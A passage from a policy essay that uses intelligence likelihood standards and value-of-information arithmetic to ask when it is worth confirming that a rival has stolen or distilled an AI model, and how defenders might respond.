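American intelligence agencies have a common standard for reporting such judgements, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It sets out seven levels of likelihood, each with two alternative terms and a percentage range.

| Terms | Range | Theft in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | At the start (5%, on the border) |
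| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | After the match (16%) |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | If the source may be repeating the match (26%) |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | If the source has his own access (74%) |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. An analyst could put the probability of theft at 74 per cent with low confidence, because it would fall to 16 per cent if the analyst learned that one man reads the newspapers. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same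 sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

However, the standard never defined the levels of confidence, and the US National Intelligence University found that agencies had used them inconsistently as a result. Analysts would be more helpful if they said what a judgement depends on and how much it would change if that proved wrong.

Readers can also misunderstand ordinary words. The American estimate called Curveball "credible", by which analysts meant that his story was technically plausible, but readers could easily think it meant he was reliable. Butler worried that a busy minister wouldn't notice the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows".

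The British government changed its practice after his review. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers, began to include a box describing how much intelligence supported them. The government also set up a team to challenge drafts and told analysts to re-examine old judgements whenever they wrote new ones. Minority views would go into the committee's minutes, and into the assessment itself if members couldn't agree.

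A bad report on the foreign laboratory might read "Multiple sources indicate that Laboratory X has stolen Model Y." Its author could defend every word, since there was a statistical test and there was a man. Using the case in which the man may have been repeating the test, a more usable version would be:

> As of 1 December, Laboratory X likely (about 65 per cent) trained its new model on answers from Model Y obtained through the developer's interface. It is unlikely (about 25 per cent) that X built the model from stolen weights, and very unlikely (about 10 per cent) that it worked independently. Confidence in these judgements is low because they depend on one comparison of outputs and one human source, who may have been repeating press reports of that comparison. There is no evidence on whether X also runs Model Y for other purposes, or who would be using it. Theft would become the most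 likely explanation if the source proved to have his own access, for instance by describing a checkpoint that the developer has never made public. Records of accounts linked to X querying Model Y on a large scale would strengthen the case for distillation.

Even a minister who disagrees with the percentages can learn from this what evidence the agency has, what it lacks, and what its officers should ask the source next.

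## When knowing changes the decision

A minister who reads that estimate still has to decide whether to act on it. A 25 per cent chance of theft is too high to ignore but too low to settle the decision, so the minister may well ask the intelligence service to find out more. That will cost money and probably take months, and the effort is wasted if the minister would do the same thing whatever the answer.

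### What an answer is worth

Decision analysts use the *value of information* to measure how much it is worth to know something before deciding. *The Value of Information in War* credits the measure to Ronald Howard of Stanford University in 1966. In the article's example, a person is deciding whether to buy an umbrella on a day with a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50, so buying one for $20 is sensible. A perfect forecast would be worth $18, because nine times in ten it would save the $20. If a friend lends the umbrella for free, the forecast is worthless, because the person would take the umbrella either way.

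In general, the value of information is the expected loss under the best choice somebody can make now, minus the expected loss if they choose after seeing a signal:

*V* = min *E*[*L*(*a*)] − Σ *P*(*s*) × min *E*[*L*(*a*) given *s*].

*L*(*a*) is the loss from taking action *a*, *E* is the expected value, and *P*(*s*) is the probability of receiving signal *s*. Each "min" means choosing the action with the smallest expected loss. The sum covers every possible signal, including silence. If every signal would lead to the same action, *V* is zero, even if the information is interesting.

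Suppose a government is deciding whether to order emergency hardening of its computer systems, which means rushing software updates and adding staff to watch the networks. The losses below are invented, and one unit might stand for $10 million.

| | Rival holds the stolen weights | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Harden | 30 (damage of 20 plus a cost of 10) | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds the weights, the expected loss is 50*p* with no action and 10 + 20*p* with hardening. These are equal when *p* is one third, so hardening is the better choice only when *p* is higher than that.

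If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival has the weights, the government's expected loss is 15 if it does nothing and 16 if it hardens, so it does nothing. If it knew the truth, it would harden only when the rival had the weights, and its expected loss would fall to 0.3 × 30, or 9. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 6, which is the most that any source could be worth to this government.

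Suppose the government can get a signal that detects 60 per cent of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. The government hardens when the signal fires and does nothing otherwise.

| What happens | Probability | Loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has the weights, signal fires | 0.18 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Rival has the weights, signal misses them | 0.12 | 50 | 6.0 |
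| Rival doesn't have them, false alarm | 0.07 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Rival doesn't have them, no signal | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

The signal lowers the expected loss from 15 to 12.1, so it is worth 2.9. Perfect knowledge would be worth 3.1 more, and missed thefts account for 2.4 of that difference. This government should spend its next pound on detecting more thefts rather than on avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary hardening.

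### When the government would act anyway

If the government instead starts out 80 per cent sure that the rival has the weights, hardening costs 26 on average and doing nothing costs 40, so it hardens. Perfect knowledge would save it the hardening cost of 10 in the one case out of five where the rival does not have the weights, so it is worth 2.

The imperfect signal is worth nothing because the government hardens whether or not it fires. If it fires, the probability rises to 96 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 64 per cent, which is still far above the one-third threshold for hardening. With the same rate of false alarms, the signal would have to catch about 89 per cent of real cases before its absence could justify standing down.

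| Probability before the signal | Best choice without it | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 30% | Do nothing | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 33⅓% | Either | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Harden | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | Harden | 2.0 | 0 |

The signal has value only when the starting probability is between about 8 and 53 per cent. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) reaches a similar result for a defender deciding which parts of a network to protect. Sensors are worth most when the probability of a threat is about 10 per cent. This peak is lower than one third because the model and its costs are different, but sensors lose value at higher probabilities for much the same reason, which is that a defender who is nearly sure of an attack has already prepared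 for it.

Higher stakes can make confirmation even less useful. If every damage figure in the example were ten times as large and hardening still cost 10, hardening would be worthwhile at any probability above about 3 per cent. A government that put the chance of theft at 30 per cent would then harden regardless of this signal. So somebody who thinks theft is likely or would be terrible can reasonably ask why a government should spend years recruiting a source in a foreign laboratory to confirm what it already assumes. This is the best argument against making such collection a priority, and it is right for some decisions.

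### Is theft that likely?

The main argument for a high starting probability is that developers protect their models poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments on security. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that the leading laboratories were not protected against a state that made them a priority target, and were not on track to be.

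This shows that a state could probably steal a model, but not that one has. A state with that ability might hold back because free models are nearly as good, or because it is waiting for something better. Banerjee notes that a theft would push laboratories to tighten their security, so a thief might get only one chance, though he suspects there would be many. A state that believed it had only one chance might not steal this year's model and instead wait for the next.

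It also matters what the 80 per cent refers to. Suppose that four states are capable of the theft, each has a one in three chance of having done it, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them holds the weights is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent. An official could be 80 per cent sure that "somebody has it" and still be at one third for each suspect, which is the point where information about that suspect is worth most. (If poor security exposes the developer to all four at once, their chances aren't independent, and the figure for each suspect would be higher.)

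The government may only need to know that somebody is using a stolen model to decide on emergency hardening of hospitals or power stations. For a measure aimed at one country, it needs to know which country is responsible.

### Cheap measures and expensive ones

General hardening, such as installing updates quickly, is worth doing even if nobody has stolen a model, because attackers can use models that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

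Many organisations have already started preparing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that this model could find such flaws on its own, and its partners had been using it to find and fix them. None of this work depended on a finding that a model had been stolen. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the same kind of preparation is needed because even the best safeguards will let some threats through.

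A model in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) helps explain why theft matters so little to these decisions. It treats theft, distillation, independent development and foreign releases as separate routes by which a capable adversary might get an adequate substitute for a restricted model, and adds up their rates. The baseline total is 0.95 a year, which implies an average wait of about 1.05 years. If theft contributed 0.2 a year of that total (a figure invented for this example), ruling it out would lengthen the average wait only to 1.33 years. Defenders would have about three more months but would still have to prepare. Commey's rates are also illustrative, so only the direction of the result is reliable.

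The argument against confirmation is weaker when a measure costs more. If hardening costs 24 instead of 10, perhaps because it means taking important services offline, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 80 per cent. A government that starts at 80 per cent then has no reason to prefer either option, and the signal, which had no value to it when hardening cost 10, is worth 2.4.

Some measures also do damage if the suspicion is wrong. In April the White House said it would explore action against those responsible for distillation campaigns, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. Such action requires identifying a culprit. Suppose a response carries a loss of 10 and limits the damage as hardening does, but adds a loss of 40 if the accused rival is innocent, perhaps because it retaliates. If the rival is 80 per cent likely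 to be guilty, responding still has the lower expected loss, 34 against 40 for not responding. Perfect knowledge is now worth 10, five times as much as before, and the imperfect signal is worth 2.6. If the signal does not appear, the government should hold back, even though it still thinks the rival is more likely guilty than not.

### One theft, several places to defend

The example so far has involved only one yes-or-no choice, which makes the argument against confirmation look stronger than it is. A real government also has to decide where to put its people and money, and it may still not know where they should go even when it is certain of the theft.

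Suppose the rival definitely has the weights and is equally likely to use them against the power grid or the banks. Hardening costs 10 for each target. An attack does 50 in damage to an unhardened target and 20 to a hardened one. The expected loss, including the cost of hardening, is 50 if the government hardens neither target, 45 if it hardens one and 40 if it hardens both, so it hardens both. If it knew the target, it could harden only that one and lose 30, so knowing the target is worth 10. Further proof of the theft is worth nothing. A source who names the right target 80 per cent of the time would still be worth 4.

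If there were ten possible targets, hardening them all would cost more than the attack, and hardening one at random would cost more than it would save on average. The government's best choice would be to do nothing and accept a loss of 50, even though it is certain an attack is coming. Knowing the target would be worth 20.

The model's version matters for similar reasons. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole break-in on its own. If the rival took a checkpoint that is good at finding flaws but poor at break-ins, the government should focus on fixing flaws quickly. If the checkpoint is no better than what anyone can download, the government needn't do anything new.

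People who assume a model has been stolen are right that cheap, general protection shouldn't wait for an intelligence report. But they are wrong to conclude that little is left to learn. The more firmly they believe in the theft, the more they should want to know who has the model, which version it is and what the holder plans to do with it.

### A finding that arrives late

All these values assume that the answer comes before the decision. *Information Perishing and Replenishment* (Grum, 1977) illustrates this with Howard's example of a company bidding for a contract. The company would gain 1/96 of a unit of profit from learning its own costs exactly before it bids, but nothing from learning them afterward.

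For a stolen model, the deadline depends on how long the model stays better than what the thief could get legally. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch AI's index of model capability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Time in first place is too strict a measure here, because a model that slips to second is still nearly as useful to a thief.

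A better deadline is the date when anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months in general ability. Epoch's October estimate for hacking was six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On the institute's shorter tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

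The gap between downloadable models and the strongest private ones may widen again. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest private American models. If the newest models keep their lead for longer, a theft is worth more to the thief, and news of the theft stays useful for longer.

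Suppose the stolen model gives its holder an advantage for six months and the damage is spread evenly over that time. Hardening still costs 10, but if the government starts late, it can prevent only the damage still to come. The starting probability is 30 per cent.

| Finding arrives after | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 month | 4.5 | 2.0 |
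| 2 months | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 months | 0 | 0 |

The signal becomes worthless after a little more than three months and perfect knowledge after four, because by then hardening would cost more than the damage it could still prevent. Both points come well before the model is out of date. This decline is much steeper than in an estimate Grum cites, that strategic intelligence in wartime loses 10 per cent of its value each month, which would leave more than half after six months. He calls that an empirical observation without a rigorous definition of value.

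The date of the theft can shift these deadlines considerably because the estimates above count from a model's release. With a six-month gap, a thief who takes a model three months before release has nine months of advantage, while one who takes it three months after release has only three. The signal would stay useful for nearly five months in the first case and about seven weeks in the second.

The timing of the damage may also depend on how the thieves use the model. If hackers use it in the first weeks to find flaws in widely used software, they can save those flaws for later, so a government that learns of the theft in time to watch for attacks may still benefit long after free models have caught up. If a laboratory uses those weeks to produce training data for its own model, that model has already gained most of the benefit by the time anyone finds out.

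Even when a finding arrives promptly, the government still has to act on it. Commey gives a formula for a similar race, between defenders installing protection and an adversary getting a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* a year and the adversary succeeds at a rate of *λ*, the chance that the defenders finish first is *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*). Defenders who need two years on average, against an adversary who needs three months, have a one in nine chance of finishing first. The same formula applies if *λ* is the rate at which a thief begins an attack. Such defenders might gain more from installing updates faster than from hearing about the theft a month earlier.

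The publicly known cases of stolen hacking tools took years to come to light, far too long for any of these deadlines. Anthropic investigated the GTG-1002 campaign in ten days, but it could read the hackers' prompts. A late finding may still help a developer close the route the thief used before its next model is ready, but that is a different decision with a later deadline.

### Possession or use

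An intelligence service with limited staff may have to choose between finding out who holds a stolen model and finding out how they use it. The worked example can show roughly what each is worth. In that example, the average damage from a rival that holds the weights was 50. Suppose half of such rivals would never use the model against this government, while the other half would do damage of 100, or 40 if the government were prepared.

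| Probability that the rival holds the weights | Value of knowing whether it does | Value of knowing whether it will use them against this government |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 |

Knowing about use is worth more in both rows, and the difference is largest for a government that already believes the model was stolen. The comparison slightly understates the value of knowing about possession, because it assumes that news about use arrives in time. A service that learns of the theft on the day it happens can warn people before anyone has run the model, while news about use often arrives as the report of an attack.

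Information about use also goes out of date faster. Grum models a situation that switches between two states with fixed probabilities, and shows that knowledge of the present state always loses value, fastest at first. Suppose a hacking unit using a stolen model against ports has a 30 per cent chance each month of moving to something else and, once it has moved, a 10 per cent chance each month of coming back. If a source reports today that the unit is attacking ports, the chance that it still is will be 70 per cent after one month, 41 per cent after three and 28 per cent after six. The chance eventually settles at 25 per cent, the same estimate an analyst with no source would have given.

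A report that the unit holds the weights will probably still be true in six months, since nobody has much reason to delete the last copy. The report may be useless by then, but only because the model will be old.

The choice also depends on who needs the intelligence. A developer deciding whether to rebuild its security needs to know only about the theft. Knowing that an adversary has the model may be enough for a government deciding how widely to give defenders access to it. Commey shows that if an adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model takes nothing away from that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding it can still be worthwhile because other criminals don't have it. A network operator deciding which systems to protect this month needs to know how adversaries are using the model.

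However, an agency could sensibly look for evidence of possession first because it is cheaper to find. The best early evidence may be in the developer's own network logs, which its staff can search without recruiting anybody, while evidence of use inside a closed facility takes a human source or a penetrated network. The agency could then spend money on finding out how the model is used only for the few holders who seem able and willing to do damage.

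A rival may also change its behaviour because it expects to be watched. *Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (2020) studies a defender who sends a few patrols wherever informants say an attack is coming. The attackers know about the informants. If one informant always reports and a patrol always follows the tip, no target is safe for a lone attacker. When the reporting is patchy, the attacker can choose places where a tip is unlikely. A government with good sources on military hackers and none on weapons laboratories should therefore expect its 60 per cent signal to get worse if the rival finds out about those sources.

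### Spies or locks

Money spent on finding a stolen model could pay for defences instead. Max Oldham's *A Value for Information*, written before 1970 for the CIA's journal, made a similar comparison for nuclear forces, between spending on intelligence and spending on weapons. Oldham started with a simulated war in which American planners had an inaccurate count of Soviet missiles, and measured how much a more accurate count reduced the damage to the United States. He valued the better count at what it would cost to get the same reduction by buying more weapons.

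He also found that greater accuracy can stop improving the outcome. With the forces expected for 1970, planners did no better knowing a Soviet launch site's exact position than knowing it to within 1,500 feet. With smaller, more accurate American weapons and much tougher Soviet sites, that threshold fell to about 300 feet. *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* (2022), a study of defenders guarding a path through a network, finds a similar limit. The further ahead the defenders can see, the fewer of them are needed, but seeing beyond half the path's length doesn't reduce the number further. Similarly, an agency might need to date the checkpoint a rival stole to within a few months of training, but gain nothing from knowing the exact day.

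Oldham's method also applies to the example. Suppose the government could buy better backups that cut the damage to an unprepared country from 50 to 40. At a 30 per cent chance of theft, they would save 3 on average, about the same as the signal's 2.9. If the backups cost 1, the government shouldn't pay much more than 1 for the signal instead. If they cost 5, they aren't worth buying for this purpose, and the signal is worth its full 2.9.

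Once the government has the backups, the signal is worth only 1.1, because a warning can then prevent less damage. An agency that estimates a new source's value before anyone has made the cheap repairs will therefore overestimate it. The backups also help against criminals, floods and downloadable models, and they don't depend on a recruit in a foreign laboratory staying alive and honest.

An advantage of intelligence over backups is that several defenders can use the same warning, while each has to buy its own backups. If ten allied governments face the same choice, one signal is worth 29 to them together. The agency that owns the source may not want to tell the other nine governments, since each one it tells makes the rival more likely to learn of it.

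## What defenders could do, and what acting gives away

An intelligence service that learns of a stolen model can limit the damage only by telling somebody or by acting itself, and the rival may notice either. The service needs to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm. A developer that tests a model nobody stole wastes some staff time, but a company wrongly put on a sanctions list may permanently lose its customers. The percentages below are rough judgements, not official standards.

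| Response | Confidence needed | Harm if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the version the rival may hold | About 5% | Some wasted staff time |
| Warning likely targets | 10–20% | Needless work, and less attention to the next warning |
| Asking a chip supplier or cloud host to check a customer | Specific facts about that customer, even if guilt is unlikely | Delays for an honest business |
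| Cutting the customer off | Well above 50% | An honest business loses its computing |
| Seizing servers or domains | Enough to persuade a judge | Outages for anyone else who uses them |
| Naming the culprit in public | 80% or more | A diplomatic quarrel, and less belief in later charges |
| Sanctions or a trade blacklist | 80% or more, though the law may ask for less | An innocent company loses suppliers, and its government may retaliate |
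| Sabotaging the rival's computers | Near certainty | An attack on a country that had done nothing |

### If a rival holds a known version

The developer still has its own copy of whatever the thief took. If a source can identify which checkpoint was stolen, the developer's staff can strip out its safeguards, as a thief would, and measure what it can do. They might find that it is good at spotting flaws in hospital software but can't carry out a break-in alone. They can also run it on widely used software to look for flaws. It will probably find many of the same ones as the thief's copy, so the thief will have fewer to use once the software's makers fix them.

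Developers give almost nothing away by testing their own copy of the stolen model, because they test their models all the time. Warning likely targets is riskier, but a warning can describe what models of this strength can do and which systems to fix first without mentioning a theft. The main danger is testing the wrong version, since the thief may have taken a different checkpoint or trained the model further.

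### If somebody is running it

Investigators who know that a stolen model is running can look for whoever supplies the chips, hosts the machines and takes the payments. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips gave the US government more control over some of these businesses. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, American suppliers now need a licence before they sell advanced chips to data centres that offer such access on a large scale. Data centres and exporters must also check who owns their customers.

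The licence requirement starts at the computing power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. On the assumptions used earlier, 330 H100s could run about 20 copies of a stolen model and some 4,000 agents. A thief could therefore rent enough chips for a serious hacking operation and stay under the limit. The limit makes more sense as a way to hinder training than as a way to hinder the use of stolen models.

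A case of suspected chip smuggling shows how slowly this route can work. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the dates for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department didn't put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive controlled American technology, until November 2026.

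Nvidia acted within weeks, but the government took another 17 months to act. Officials had also inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, so the company knew it was under suspicion. If it had been running a stolen model, it would have had more than a year to move the files.

The department listed six other companies alongside Megaspeed, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. An Alibaba spokesperson called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, points out that officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion without describing any violation by Apex. Officials may have had evidence that they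 chose not to publish, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

If a cloud host will help and the law allows it, investigators may do better to copy the customer's disks before the host cuts the customer off. The disks could hold the weights, which the developer could compare with its own. Cutting the customer off first would stop one operation, but the thief could start again elsewhere from another copy.

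### If somebody uses it in attacks

Evidence of use gives defenders the most options, since an attack involves servers, software flaws and victims. In August 2026, for example, the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two tools belonging to QTFY, the Chinese contractor group described earlier. The tools were QScan, a scanner, and QTRouter, which disguised where traffic came from. QScan ran on many scattered machines that all reported to central domains, as Lee explains, so the seizure would have cut those machines off from their operators.

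On the same day, the NSA, the FBI and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published a warning about the group. In its press release, the NSA (2026) tells organisations to install updates, isolate critical systems and search their networks for the technical traces listed in the warning. The timing was sensible because QTFY would already know from the seizure that investigators had found its servers, so publishing the traces gave away little more.

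Nobody has reported that QTFY used a stolen model, and a seizure like this wouldn't reach a model in a private data centre. The authorities could seize the hackers' attack servers, and the hackers would have to build new ones, perhaps with the model's help. That might gain defenders some weeks. But this seizure came almost two years after QTFY's break-ins at US Energy Department laboratories, which dated from September 2024, and a response that slow would be far too slow for a stolen model.

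A government could also break into the rival's network and delete the weights. It would need to find every copy, and it would lose its access to the network as soon as somebody noticed.

### Altering the answers

Providers can respond to distillers less visibly by subtly altering the answers they send to suspected accounts, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. This may make the copied data less useful, but only if the provider suspects the right accounts.

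Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the provider's software flags 90 per cent of distillers' accounts and 1 per cent of honest ones. About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would be honest. A provider could reduce that share by looking for groups of linked accounts, as Anthropic did, but some honest customers would still receive bad answers.

Many people distil models legitimately. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers and that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. If a provider mistakes a legitimate researcher for an adversary and subtly worsens its answers, the researcher may publish false results without realising that anything is wrong, whereas a blocked account would be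 obvious. Providers should therefore have stronger evidence of misuse before they alter answers than before they ask a customer for identification.

There is some evidence that these defences work. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is a single anonymous source, and the model's unusual size, roughly 3 trillion weights, may also have contributed to the delay.

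### What followed the September threat

After the advisory came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", CNN reported. The US government took at least four relevant measures over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Leon Ding | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
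| 20 October | Order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Users' data could reach the Chinese government |
| 16 November | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Getting round the limits on chip sales |
| 23 November | Entity List: Megaspeed, Alibaba's Apex and five others | Risk of diverting chips |

None of these was officially a punishment for distillation, and no such punishment had come to light by late November. Lack of evidence may not be the reason. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but the administration held it back to avoid friction with Beijing. A better source inside DeepSeek would probably not have changed that decision.

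A listing might not have stopped the copying either. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List as Zhipu, its other name, in January 2025. That was more than a year before the company allegedly distilled GPT-5.5. The list makes it harder to buy American chips, but it doesn't stop anyone from opening accounts through a proxy.

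The October sanctions are the closest precedent for a stolen model. They rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the act requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Just Security advises against using the act to punish distillation, because it is unclear whether answers that a company sends to customers can be trade secrets. Weights that the developer kept private would qualify much more easily. If the government could prove that weights were stolen, it would have a firmer legal basis for punishing the theft than for punishing distillation.

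Four of the five entities dispute, or have reason to dispute, their part in the case. The State Department sanctioned the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, saying that MiraclePlus had given Ding's company seed money in return for a stake. In The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denies having invested and says nobody contacted it beforehand. If it is telling the truth, contacting it first might have prevented the mistake. But officials rarely warn a target, because it could move its money before the sanctions begin.

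### How acting exposes a source

A rival that sees a government act on intelligence will ask how the government knew. British codebreakers faced this problem in January 1917, when they intercepted a telegram from Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister. He proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war, and offered to help Mexico regain Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The British wanted to show the Americans the telegram, but doing so might reveal that they could read German codes and that they had taken it from an American diplomatic cable, which Washington had let the Germans use.

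Reginald Hall, who ran British naval intelligence, held the telegram back and looked for another copy. The German ambassador in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, and a British agent obtained that version from the telegraph office there. It differed from the original in small details. When American newspapers printed it on 1 March, the Germans looked for a leak in Washington and Mexico City and kept using their codes.

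The British gave the telegram to the American ambassador about five weeks after intercepting it, partly because finding a second copy took time and partly because Hall was waiting to see whether German submarine attacks would bring the Americans into the war anyway. A five-week delay is tolerable if a stolen model keeps its advantage for six months.

An agency with a source in a foreign laboratory could do what Hall did. If the source reports that hackers used a stolen model against a shipping company, investigators can search the company's servers for evidence of the attack and base any public statement on what they find there. If they find nothing, the agency may have to choose between keeping quiet and losing the source.

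Quiet action can also reveal a source. In an invented example, a source reports that the rival's hackers have used the stolen model to find a secret flaw in a popular email program. The rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a leak. If it does, there is a 90 per cent chance that the email company will fix the flaw this month. If it doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that the company will fix it because somebody else found it. If the flaw is then fixed, the rival should raise its estimate of a leak from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent.

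| What the rival sees | Chance of a leak, in its view | The same, if outsiders find 20% of such flaws each month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| The email company fixes one secret flaw | 67% | 33% |
| It fixes two secret flaws, found separately | 97% | 69% |

The defenders can reduce the suspicion by putting the fix in a large routine update. British forces in the Mediterranean did something similar in the Second World War when they learned from broken ciphers where Axis supply ships would sail. They usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the crews could see it before attacking. AI now makes this kind of cover easier, because companies are using their own models to find so many flaws that one more fix looks ordinary.

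A private complaint to the rival government avoids a public quarrel but does little to protect the source, because it alerts the people most likely to look for one. Even a company that relies on its own records reveals information by acting. When Anthropic explained in February how it had traced the distillers, they learned which habits to change.

### Getting a warning to a hospital

The people who learn of a theft usually have to rely on a hospital's own staff to fix its computers, but those staff usually can't read secret reports. One option is for agencies to brief an employee who has a security clearance, which is government permission to see secrets. But vetting can take months, and the employee generally can't share the details with uncleared colleagues. A large developer may have several cleared people, while a small hospital probably has none.

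Agencies can also declassify a finding, or write a version that leaves out how they got it. Some American intelligence reports have a "tearline", a mark that separates the main report from text below it that is fit for a wider audience. The version that reaches the most people is usually a public advisory with technical indicators, such as the network addresses and file names that hackers use. The September advisory is labelled "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it. Defence contractors can get more from an NSA centre that offers them free help, but the centre isn't meant for ordinary hospitals.

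Indicators work well against hackers like QTFY, whose servers have addresses, but a stolen model may have no address that a hospital would ever see. Hospital administrators couldn't do much with the news that a foreign government probably holds Model Y. They could act on an instruction to update a certain remote-access program by Friday, which wouldn't mention the theft. Hospitals receive many such instructions, though, and couldn't tell that this one matters more. CISA could add some urgency by listing the program's flaw in its public catalogue of flaws that attackers already use, although only federal civilian agencies have to act on the catalogue.

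The gap is harder to close between agencies and developers, because each has something the other needs. An agency may have found a suspicious file on a foreign network without knowing what it is. The developer could recognise the file but doesn't know that the agency has it. The developer could give the agency a *hash* of each checkpoint's files in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it is always the same for identical files. The agency could then check a file without telling the developer where it came from, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over its model. This would fail if the thief had changed the file even slightly, such as by converting it to another format, and the two sides would then have to talk.

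Companies also find it hard to share information with each other. CNAS says that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the requests go to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them. Amazon promises customers that it won't pass their prompts and answers to model developers. CNAS adds that privacy rules and other legal limits make it difficult for developers to share live data about suspicious accounts. Amazon's promise protects hospitals and law firms as well as distillers, so weakening it would also hurt legitimate customers. Companies could still share the network addresses and timing patterns that the advisory asks for, since these don't reveal what customers write.

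Mahmood (2026) testified to Congress in April for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, proposed that the national security agencies advise and assist AI companies "upon request" and that the government staff its AI offices with more technical talent. More expertise would help agencies understand what they find. But a developer that hasn't noticed a theft won't request help, so the agencies also need to be willing to contact developers first.

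### Whether to accuse and punish

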